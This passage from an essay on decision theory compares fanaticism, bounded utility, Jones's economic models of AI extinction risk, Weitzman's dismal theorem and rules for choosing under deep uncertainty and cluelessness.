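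Recklessness is nearly the same as what Wilkinson and many others call fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity. Giving it up has an obvious practical problem, since someone who prefers the first ticket to the last could pay to swap back and then start the chain again.

Someone with the utility function above and a K of 1,000 years would stop after five trades, with a 95% chance of 100,000 years. If K were a million years, they would stop after eight. Ordinary risk aversion isn't enough to guarantee that a person stops trading with the devil. If utility is the logarithm of the number of years, a person would stop after about 100 of these trades, but would keep trading if the prizes grew faster.

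A threshold of one in a million does much worse here. Someone who follows it accepts 1,374 trades, refuses the next, and ends up with a chance barely above one in a million. So a rule meant to prevent reckless gambles allows one almost as bad as those it forbids.

Beckstead and Thomas also argue against stopping early. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A redesign would save 10,000 instead, except that in 1% of the cases where the machine would have worked, it would save only 999. A second redesign would save 100,000, or 998 in the same rare cases. Each change looks like a clear improvement. After a thousand of them, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person must reject one of these changes, even though each saves only one fewer person in the rare cases and ten times as many people in the other cases where the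 machine works.

### The defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism and begins by questioning the intuition against it. Psychologists have found that people handle small probabilities badly. Mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another study, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are good evidence that we wrongly treat 1% as zero, but weaker evidence that we are wrong to treat 1 in 10^100 as zero.

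Another argument, from Wilkinson, is that if one gamble is better than another, it should still be better when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same number. Bounded utility violates this. With a K of 1,000 lives, a 90% chance of saving two people is better than saving one for certain, but a 90% chance of saving 20,000 is worse than saving 10,000 for certain. Wilkinson finds this incoherent, because one more life always adds the same value. Defenders of bounded utility can agree about the value and still think it reasonable to be more cautious when more is at stake. Threshold rules can meet Wilkinson's condition, but they lead to the sudden jumps described above.

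Wilkinson's most original argument concerns uncertainty about things we can't change. Imagine someone who believes that a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives is never better than saving one life for certain. This person wants to maximise total value across all of history, but is unsure how good life was in ancient Egypt. Their probabilities for its value follow a Cauchy distribution, with half the probability within a million lives' worth of the median.

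Because this distribution is so wide, one extra life makes little difference to the chance of reaching any particular total. Saving the life raises the chance of reaching the median total by about one in three million, while the gamble raises it by about one in two million if the prize is large enough. Wilkinson shows that the gamble also raises the chance more for every other total. Under stochastic dominance, an option that is more likely to reach every possible total is better. The person must therefore now choose the gamble, only because of their doubts about Egypt.

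Suppose also that years of research could resolve these doubts. If the true value of ancient Egypt makes no difference to the ranking, the person would prefer to save the one life whatever they discovered. They therefore have to choose the gamble now, knowing they would reject it if they learned more. Wilkinson calls this the Indology Objection because the example uses the ancient Indus Valley instead of Egypt.

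This is a serious problem for threshold rules. Bounded utility avoids it because the true value of the past affects the ranking, but Wilkinson finds that dependence even worse. The argument also needs very wide uncertainty about the value of the past. If the range of possible values were narrow enough, the gamble would not do better for every total.

### A ticket with no fair price

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) describes a very similar problem for fanaticism. Its character Lin values money in proportion to its amount and owns a St Petersburg ticket. She prefers the ticket to any finite sum. But the ticket is certain to pay only a finite prize, so she would prefer anything worth more than every finite sum to the ticket. No sure outcome is therefore exactly as good as the ticket, and inventing new infinite numbers for its value doesn't help.

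Someone across town offers Lin $100 plus another St Petersburg ticket, based on a different coin, in exchange for hers. The $100 more than covers the $50 return taxi fare, so she goes. There she learns that the other coin has already been tossed and that the other ticket pays $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket paid, so she was certain to end up $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home.

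She has violated what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which says that if you would prefer A to B after learning the answer to some question, whatever the answer is, you should prefer A to B now. Savage's version applied to questions with finitely many answers. Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who accepts Savage's version for the usual reasons should accept theirs, because ordinary questions can have infinitely many answers.

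Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't depend on expected utility theory. A fanatic can always find a second prize so large that a 50% chance of it beats the first, then a third so large that a 25% chance of it beats the second, and so on. A gamble with these prizes is better than any of its possible outcomes. Their argument assumes only transitivity and the principle that an option is at least as good as another if it always turns out at least as well.

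These results don't exclude infinite value. According to Russell's *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (2020), preferences that satisfy the relevant principle can rank some goods infinitely far above others, as long as utility is bounded at each level. The problem comes from finite prizes whose values increase without limit. Lehmann similarly notes that Aumann's argument counts against unbounded utility but not against assigning infinite utility to a long and happy life.

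One reply open to fanatics is that each of Lin's choices was reasonable when she made it, and that rationality doesn't require a person's choices at different times to fit together. Russell and Isaacs answer that this reply would undermine Savage's principle too. Another is to limit the principle to options that are not better than every one of their possible outcomes. That saves fanaticism but looks ad hoc.

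The objection is about what Lin would prefer if she learned the answer, so it applies even though nobody can sell her a real St Petersburg ticket and nobody will ever learn the total value of the future.

Wilkinson's Indology Objection and the story of Lin rest on the same criticism, that people have preferences they know more information would reverse, so a fanatic can't make the first objection and dismiss the second. Bounded utility does better on this point than fanaticism or a threshold rule because it satisfies the Countable Sure Thing Principle.

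### Infinite prizes

Fanaticism also makes any chance of an infinite prize better than any finite gain. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life beats a sure gain, then the same chance of an endless life, which is at least as good, beats it too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build a utopia, but if they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite value. They would continue until they were completely certain that it would fail.

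Today this might change our reasons more than our actions, since helping civilisation survive and flourish may be the best way to pursue both finite and infinite value. But the main reason to prevent climate change would then be that doing so slightly raises the chance of infinite value, and the harm to future generations would hardly matter.

### Believing that the world is finite is not enough

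Believing that the future can contain only so much value may not avoid these problems if you have any doubt about it. This is a belief about the world, whereas bounded utility is a way of choosing. Suppose you are certain, except for one chance in a billion, that the total can't exceed 10^12 cluster lifetimes. If you assign that remaining probability to the Aquila game, your expected value is undefined, as Wilkinson's argument about small probabilities implies. If your utility always lies between −1 and 1, the same chance can add or subtract at most one billionth of a unit of expected utility.

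A limit on utility therefore works even if the world has no limits. Tail discounting does too, because it removes the extreme outcomes. Believing that the world is finite works only if the belief is completely certain, and very few people could justify such certainty about the distant future.

Bounded utility may have a similar weakness if we are unsure whether it is the right theory. Some philosophers treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and combine the utilities from different theories in a weighted sum. If the sum gives a weight of 0.999 to a bounded theory and 0.001 to one that values every life equally without limit, the total is still unbounded, so it recommends fanatical gambles. Beckstead and Thomas show that this follows from fairly modest assumptions: each theory uses expected utility, you do too, and you never go against a choice all your theories agree on.

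One alternative is to follow only the theory you find most probable, which gives the others no weight. A person with 51% confidence in bounded utility would then choose as if certain of it, and a small change in that confidence could reverse their decisions about the far future.

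## How do economic models weigh unlimited growth against extinction?

Economists who compare growth with disaster usually start with one person's consumption, the goods and services the person uses in a year. They convert it into utility with a standard formula that has one adjustable number, the risk-aversion parameter. This number determines whether utility has an upper limit, and so whether infinite growth could justify almost any risk of extinction.

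### The risk-aversion parameter

Let c be a person's yearly consumption, in units that make today's average 1, and let γ be the risk-aversion parameter. The formula is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1.

The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive, on a scale where death has a utility of 0. When consumption is c, a small extra unit adds c^(−γ) to utility. Doubling a person's consumption therefore halves the value of an extra dollar to them if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

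When γ is above 1, the exponent 1−γ is negative, so c^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, and utility approaches an upper limit of ū. With γ = 2, utility is ū − 1/c. If today's consumption is set to 1, doubling it adds 1/2 to utility and infinite consumption would add 1, so the first doubling provides half of all the possible benefit from growth. With γ = 1, every doubling adds the same 0.69, so utility has no upper limit.

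| γ | Utility as consumption grows | Utility as consumption falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | rises without limit | stops at ū |
| 1 | rises without limit | falls without limit |
| above 1 | stops at ū | falls without limit |

No version of the formula has both an upper and a lower limit. The limits also apply only to one person's utility in one year, not to the value of a whole future, so adding people or years can still make the total arbitrarily large.

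### How long should society run a dangerous AI?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), applies this formula to society's choice of how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year it runs, consumption grows by 10%, but there is a 1% chance that the AI kills everyone. If humanity survives, consumption stays constant after the AI is turned off.

Jones values the lives at risk using the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they value avoiding one death at $10 million. That figure is typical for the United States and implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption.

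Running the AI for one year therefore costs 6% of a year's consumption (a 1% risk times a value of six) and gains 10%. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more multiples of their consumption. Society should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the cost then equals the gain. The value of a year of life, in multiples of consumption, is u(c)/(c × c^(−γ)). With γ = 1 this is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when consumption has risen 55-fold. With γ = 2 it is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen 57%.

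| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year brings a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so society should never start, for any of these values of γ. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

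The contrast between the rows is more robust than those figures. With γ = 2, the total risk worth accepting never exceeds about 5.4%, no matter how fast the growth or how low the yearly risk. With γ = 1, society accepts more total risk when the yearly risk is lower. If the yearly risk is 0.5%, society should run the AI for 140 years, with about a 50% chance of extinction.

### Infinite consumption

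In Jones's second model, all the extinction risk comes at the moment society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% chance of dying in any year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. A growth curve that reaches infinity is undefined after that point, but Jones treats consumption as infinite from then on. If γ is above 1, the utility of infinite consumption is ū.

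The table gives the largest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With γ = 2, ū is 7 and today's utility is 6. Going from 6 to 7 would be worth a 1-in-7 risk of extinction if consumption would otherwise stay constant. But ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, after discounting for the wait, so the acceptable risk is 1 in 14, or 7.1%.

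When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1. Rejecting a utility function because of what it recommends is reasonable, but it means the moderate answer comes partly from choosing a function that gives it.

There is also evidence for setting γ to 2. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) takes 2 as a plausible value from a wide variety of studies. But I doubt that such evidence can establish an upper limit on utility. Suppose γ is 2 up to ten times today's consumption and 1 above that. This function would fit choices between ordinary incomes equally well. For a thousandfold rise in consumption, it gives a utility gain of 1.36 instead of 1.00, a modest difference. For infinite consumption, however, it justifies any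 extinction risk short of certainty. The 7.1% figure therefore depends on extending a utility function far beyond any income anyone has had.

### Longer lives

An AI that made people rich might also cure diseases. If it halved the death rate, life expectancy in the model would rise from 100 to 200 years, and the acceptable extinction risk with γ = 2 and 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units". An extra year of life keeps its value, while extra consumption is worth less and less to people who already have plenty.

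Most of the increase comes from longer lives, not from γ. The model gives each year 1% less weight than the one before because it is later (after allowing for births) and another 1% less because of deaths. At a combined 2%, a constant level of welfare forever counts as much as 50 years of it. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate to 1.5%, which raises the equivalent to about 67 years. A 25% risk of extinction would reduce that to 50 again, so longer lives alone would justify a risk of that size.

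Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether people also live longer. Jones lowers the rate at which he discounts the future from 1% to −0.45%. Without longer lives, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ = 2 then falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. With longer lives, it rises from 30% to 91%.

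Much of that 91% comes from holding the birth rate fixed, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. If the combined rate fell to zero, welfare with AI would be infinite and any risk short of certainty would again be worth taking. Limiting each person's utility doesn't prevent this, because the infinity now comes from the number of people. Jones also tries a version with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, in which doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%.

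Jones assumes that the death rate would halve and that society must take the risk now or never, but notes that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, a post that builds on the model, reported after a correction to its code in 2025 that some parameter values favour a pause. Jones also counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would disagree, and counting extinction as worse would lower every figure in the table.

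### How much is it worth spending to lower the risk?

Jones's next paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that AI is coming and estimates how much safety is worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

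The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. If only people alive today count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Adding future people equal in number to the present population, each with twice as much life ahead as an average American has now, raises the best spending rate to 29.5%.

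The risk-aversion parameter matters much less here. With the value of life held fixed, changing γ from 2 to 1 or 3 moves the baseline answer only to about 18% or 14%. The model is based on what people would pay to keep the lives they have, so its answer doesn't depend on how good infinite wealth would be. Government agencies already use the $10 million figure for safety rules, although it comes from much smaller risks.

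The result depends on how effective the spending would be, which nobody has measured. If spending a year's output would remove only a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life, the time available and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the rest. A government has to choose one amount without knowing which values are right, and the average may not be the best choice.

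In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner also find that very large spending is justified, and that in some cases people should prefer not to develop such AI at all. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is a better guide for governments than longtermism. Standard analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks, whereas one prominent longtermist argument would require that spending even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices.

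### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Extinction is a finite loss in all these models because death has a utility of 0. With γ = 2, however, Jones's formula is u = 7 − 1/c, which is negative when consumption is below a seventh of today's US average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, this means that living on less than that is worse than being dead, and that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. This doesn't affect Jones's results, because everyone in the models either dies or gets richer, but an AI disaster might leave people alive and destitute.

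Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, studied what happens when consumption might fall towards zero, using climate change as his example. His "dismal theorem" concerns how much consumption society should give up today to have one more unit for certain in the distant future.

1. Let Y be the natural logarithm of future consumption. An extra unit of consumption is then worth e^(−γY), which grows exponentially as Y falls.
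2. If Y follows a bell curve with a known spread, very low values are so improbable that the expected worth of the extra unit is finite.
3. Nobody knows the spread. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, and it might be larger than it looks.
4. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. It looks similar in the middle, but its tails are heavy.
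5. The probabilities in those tails fall more slowly than e^(−γY) rises, so the expected worth of the extra unit is infinite.

Suppose γ is 2 and the estimated spread is one unit of Y. Each one-unit fall in Y divides consumption by about 2.7 and makes an extra unit of consumption 7.4 times as valuable. Between ten and eleven units below the average, the bell curve's density falls by a factor of about 36,000. The density of a Student-t curve based on ten observations falls by a factor of only 2.6, so probability times value is still rising. With more observations, this rise starts further below the average, but no finite number of observations prevents it.

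The expected utility of the future depends on γ. When γ is above 1, it is minus infinity because of the lower tail. When γ is below 1, it is plus infinity because utility has no upper limit and the upper tail is heavy too. When γ is exactly 1, it is finite, unless the tails are as heavy as a Cauchy distribution's, in which case it is undefined. The same beliefs about the world can therefore give the future an infinitely negative or infinitely positive expected utility, depending on γ. Weitzman's result about the extra unit holds more broadly, for any γ above 0.

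The answer also depends on what people believe before they see any data. Weitzman concedes that it is finite if they initially think huge spreads are improbable enough. Its size then depends on exactly how improbable they think those spreads are, and observations can't settle that.

### When does the theorem apply?

William Nordhaus, in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), replied that the theorem needs two strong assumptions. Utility has to fall to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of extremely low consumption has to shrink very slowly.

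Nordhaus thought that the first assumption was unrealistic. Suppose deflecting an asteroid that might reduce consumption to zero would cost $10 trillion. With γ above 1, zero consumption counts as an infinite loss, so society should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive. This is the same objection raised against fanaticism, but it concerns an infinite loss rather than a vast gain.

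Nordhaus examined the second assumption using a simpler heavy tail, in which the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its present level is proportional to c^a. The expected loss is then infinite only if γ is at least 1 + a. If a = 3, a fall to a hundredth of today's consumption is 1,000 times rarer than a fall to a tenth, and γ must be at least 4 for the expected loss to be infinite.

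Nordhaus estimated a from changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimate was 4.2 when he used every fall of more than about 15%, and 2.4 when he used only falls of more than 70%. The loss would then be infinite only for γ above about 5.2 or 3.4, respectively, and both thresholds are higher than the values of 2 and 3 in Jones's tables. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun".

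These data are reassuring about the kind of disaster they contain, but they are weaker evidence about a global one, because a collapsing country can still get aid and trade from the rest of the world. The estimate for the worst falls is also imprecise. If it were one standard error lower, the threshold for γ would be about 2.6. The most extreme observations also all come from one country, Liberia.

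Weitzman's tail also has a different shape. With ten observations, a fall to one ten-thousandth of today's consumption is about 1,000 times rarer than a fall to one hundredth, if both are far out in the tail. With a tail where a = 3, the larger fall is a million times rarer. The past disasters in Nordhaus's data can't show which shape holds for worse ones.

The two economists also disagreed about the climate evidence. Weitzman used 22 studies to make what he called a very crude estimate that doubling greenhouse gases would bring a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Nordhaus objected that Weitzman had averaged the studies' upper limits, and that combining their evidence first would give a narrower range. He also used ice cores to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming. Weitzman had already answered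 that kind of argument by arguing that even if warming has a ceiling, nobody knows how much damage such temperatures would do.

Nordhaus's best point, in my view, is that the theorem concerns the prospects for the future as a whole and does not compare policies, which is what a government has to do. If nothing can be done about the very worst outcomes, they don't affect the comparison because they are the same under every policy. The theorem is a problem for choosing between policies only when a policy changes the chance of those outcomes, as reducing emissions or making AI safer might.

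Nordhaus's published reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

### Capping the loss

Weitzman kept the answer finite by setting a floor under consumption and treating anything below it as death. He chose the floor using something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. Jones's models put a value on extinction in a similar way. If each person values civilisation at λ times a year's consumption and γ is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. The share of consumption worth giving up to remove a risk with probability q is then qλ/(1 + qλ).

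| λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Worth paying to remove a 1-in-200 risk | Worth paying to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 99.8% | 50% |

Every entry is finite, but the right-hand column ranges from a trivial cost to half of everything. A λ of about 100 matches what people pay to reduce small risks to their own lives. Weitzman thought λ should be much higher for civilisation, which is plausible because extinction would also prevent all later lives. But nobody has observed a choice that would reveal how much higher. For a 1-in-200 risk, even the lowest row justifies a very large effort. For a 1-in-100,000 risk, the answer depends almost entirely on the analyst's choice of λ.

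## How should one choose when no probability can be defended?

Jones's model of running a dangerous AI uses a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Jones made up that figure, and no evidence shows whether 0.1% or 5% would be better. The expected value exists, unlike that of a Cauchy distribution, but it depends on a probability nobody can defend.

### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urn

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people can work out the probabilities, either by reasoning, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases. A champagne maker who knows what share of the bottles will burst can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Under uncertainty, there are no similar cases to count, as when someone founds a new kind of business.

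Many decision theorists reply that a rational person still has a personal probability for every event, revealed by the bets they accept. Savage's axioms support this view. In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described bets that are hard to reconcile with it. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The player draws one ball.

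| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| C | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| D | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. The first preference implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies that black is more probable than red, because yellow pays the same in C and D. No single probability for black fits both choices, whatever the person's utility for money.

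Ellsberg did not think these people were simply confused. The chance of winning is exactly 1/3 with A and 2/3 with D, but it could be anything from 0 to 2/3 with B and from 1/3 to 1 with C. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest possible chance is using an imprecise probability and will choose A and D.

With an urn, people at least know every possible result. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe a scale that covers harder cases, which W. E. Walker and colleagues devised for policy analysts. Near the top, people have adequate statistics. Further down, they can list scenarios but can't say how probable each one is. Below that, they lack a sound basis even for the scenarios, and at the bottom they are unaware of their own ignorance. Specialists call the lower part of the scale deep uncertainty, and the effects of AI systems far beyond present ones surely belong there.

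### Do unforeseen effects cancel out?

*The Cluelessness Objection* describes an imaginary doctor who saved a pregnant woman's life many centuries ago. The woman turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we don't know most of the consequences of anything we do, so a moral theory that judges acts by their consequences can't guide us.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, explains why the effects of a small act don't die away. Someone who stops to help an old woman across the road delays other travellers by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child it is. Everything that child does is then also an effect of stopping to help, and so are the lives of the child's descendants.

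The actual effects are unlikely to cancel out either. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. The total will typically be about 80 units away from zero, and with a million effects it will be about 800 away. If the act also brings an immediate benefit of one unit, the chance that it turns out better overall is only about 50.4% with 10,000 later effects.

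But the expected effects may still cancel. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is a matching story in which failing to help her does. If the two are equally probable, they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, and the immediate benefit decides the matter. (This assumes that the far future has an expected value at all, which Wilkinson's model puts in doubt.)

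Treating the stories as equally probable relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and careless use of it does lead to contradictions. If you know nothing about a book's colour, you could give "red" a probability of 1/2, because the book is either red or not, or 1/10, because you can name ten colours. Greaves replies that some limited version of the principle must be right, since medical statistics depend on similar assumptions, and that it clearly applies to the matching stories.

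Greaves thinks the serious problem is what she calls complex cluelessness. Charities that hand out bednets against malaria have good data on the lives they save. But saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, and there are reasonable arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Foreign money for clinics might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide healthcare. The arguments on one side don't mirror those on the other, so there is no symmetry to justify giving each side 50%, and that number would be a guess like any other.

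*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes the line between the simple and the complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Burch-Brown (2014) is more optimistic, and argues on statistical grounds in *Clues for Consequentialists* that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we have good reason to follow them. This works well for effects that people have observed many times, but nobody has a sample of completed long-run futures from which to learn which patterns made them better.

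Greaves also points out that choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, yet few people feel paralysed by such choices. Donors may worry too much, or their discomfort may have another source.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The bednet arguments are at least familiar, but other consequences depend on discoveries that nobody has made, and Popper argued that we can't describe such discoveries in advance. Philosophers call this unawareness. A person may never have thought of an outcome, or may have only a vague idea of it, such as "AI systems take over", which covers futures of very different value.

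*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) makes the fullest recent case that unawareness leaves altruists without guidance. The argument applies to people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times.

1. To prefer one act to another on these grounds, a person must have reason to think that an idealised version of themselves, able to weigh up every consequence, would give it the higher expected value.
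2. If the person's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason, and they can't call the two acts equal either.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences is in fact that coarse.

So nobody has an impartial reason to prefer one act over another. But people still have other reasons to choose, including compassion and rules against dishonesty.

DiGiovanni doubts that the unknown consequences cancel out as the matching stories did, because discovering a new consideration should also change someone's expectations about the ones still undiscovered. An exact balance would be hard to maintain through many such discoveries. That seems right, but an exact balance isn't necessary. It would be enough to expect the unknown consequences to be small compared with the known ones. The case against expecting this relies on how often new considerations have reversed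 altruists' conclusions.

Another objection is that people also have vague models and overlook things in everyday life, yet they aren't clueless. DiGiovanni replies that people understand the mechanisms much better in everyday situations and have succeeded in similar ones before. The difference is real, but many decisions fall between the two cases. A law on AI safety testing, for example, has some effects that resemble those of past safety laws and others that have no precedent.

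Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats much unawareness as a result of not having thought enough. People who are surprised by an argument often already knew all the relevant facts but had never combined them. More thought can reduce this kind of unawareness, but it can't supply facts that nobody knows, such as the result of an experiment that hasn't been run.

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for criticisms of DiGiovanni's argument. It drew 76 essays, and according to Aldred (2026), *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, the judges did not significantly change their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their unchanged views are only modest evidence that the argument is sound.

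One of the prize-winning essays defended a version of "bracketing", which means leaving out the consequences one is clueless about. A donor might then buy bednets for the sake of the children they protect. But the donor may have reason to think the nets will help some people in the far future and harm others, and bracketing doesn't remove those effects. Two judges doubted that the best-motivated versions would give much guidance.

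### Four rules for one bet

Suppose an act gains 100 if some event happens and loses 80 if it doesn't, while doing nothing gives 0. The evidence supports only a range for the event's probability p, from 0.3 to 0.6. The act's expected value is

100p − 80(1 − p) = 180p − 80,

which runs from −26 to +28. The act is better than doing nothing if p is above 4/9, or about 0.44. The table applies four rules to this choice, with two versions of the last.

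| Rule | Acting | Doing nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any option that is best for some p in the range | best above 0.44 | best below 0.44 | either |
| Choose the best worst case | −26 | 0 | do nothing |
| Use a single best guess, here 0.45 | +1 | 0 | act |
| Choose what is good enough over most of the range, if "good enough" is at least 0 | 52% of the range | all of it | do nothing |
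| The same, if "good enough" is at least 10 | 33% of the range | none of it | act |

The first rule gives no guidance here, and it allows a person to choose an act because of one probability at the edge of the range, however bad the act looks at all the others. The worst-case rule also depends on a single probability. If the act gained a million instead of 100 when the event happened, the gain would far outweigh the loss even at a probability of 0.3, but the rule would still recommend doing nothing if the range started low enough.

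The philosopher John Broome recommends the third rule for climate policy. He accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities, and his advice is to "do your best" with a subjective estimate. The rule always gives an answer, but in this example the answer changes if the best guess falls from 0.45 to 0.44.

The fourth rule is robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes it as a replacement for maximising utility when probabilities are unreliable. The person decides what outcome would be good enough, then looks for the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. The standard matters a great deal, as the last two rows show. A firm that will go bankrupt without a gain of at least 10 can sensibly set its standard at 10, and it has little reason to do nothing.

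Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, developed computer methods for finding robust policies. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a policy combining the two. They simulated how people would respond and selected 1,611 sets of plausible assumptions about the economy and the climate. In each simulated future, they measured how far each policy fell short of the best one. The combined policy could do better than a tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the technology had increasing returns to scale or people learned about it by using it. They then searched for futures that would overturn this result. Such a search is useful under any decision rule because it identifies the assumptions on which the result depends.

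If we choose the option that is best over the largest share of the range, adding a similar option can change the choice. In the example, acting is best over 52% of the range and doing nothing over 48%, so we would act. Now add a second version of the act, which gains 110 or loses 90. It is best when p is above 0.5, which is a third of the range, so the original version is now best over only 19%. We would now choose to do nothing, which is still best over 48%, although neither it nor the original act has changed. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which two similar candidates split the vote. A fixed standard for "good enough" avoids the problem because an option's score doesn't depend on what else is available. For the same reason, they reject RAND's usual method of measuring a policy against the best alternative.

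Any rule that counts shares of the range faces a more basic objection. If all the probabilities between 0.3 and 0.6 are equally likely to be the right one, the overall probability of the event is their average, 0.45. As Savage pointed out, the person then has a single probability after all. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that if the evidence supports only a range, no number in it is the right one, so a share of the range isn't a probability. They are unsure how many people this will persuade. The reply also makes it harder to see why a share of 52% should matter if it isn't a chance of being right.

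### Degrees of preference and third options

The first rule is all or nothing. If p ranged from 0.45 to 0.6, acting would be best throughout. If the lower end were 0.44, the rule would permit either choice, even though the range is almost the same. Magnus Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, argues that one option can instead be more or less strongly justified. Vinding's suggested formula divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected values by half the combined width of those ranges. Acting scores 0.94 when p runs from 0.44 to 0.6, but only 0.04 when it runs from 0.3 to 0.6.

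One judge objected that nobody can say exactly where such a range ends. In the example, lowering the bottom of the range from 0.3 to 0.25 makes the score for acting negative. Scores near zero are therefore of very little use, but a score of 0.94 would stay positive after most small changes to the range.

In his competition essay, Elliott Thornley looks for options that we can rule out even if the main ones are incomparable. For example, if a half-hearted version of the act either gains 40 or loses 50, it beats doing nothing when p is 0.6 and beats the full act when p is 0.3, so neither alternative is better than it at every probability. But a coin toss between the full act and doing nothing has an expected value 10 higher than the half-hearted version, whatever p is. This is a good reason to reject the half-hearted version, and it doesn't require settling on one value of p.

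Thornley would then choose an option that is uniquely best for some probability in the range. One judge replied with the example of someone who works for a relatively responsible AI company. Staying might be best on one set of probabilities but terrible on another set, which favours leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development. The judge thought that being best on one set was too weak a reason to override other moral views.

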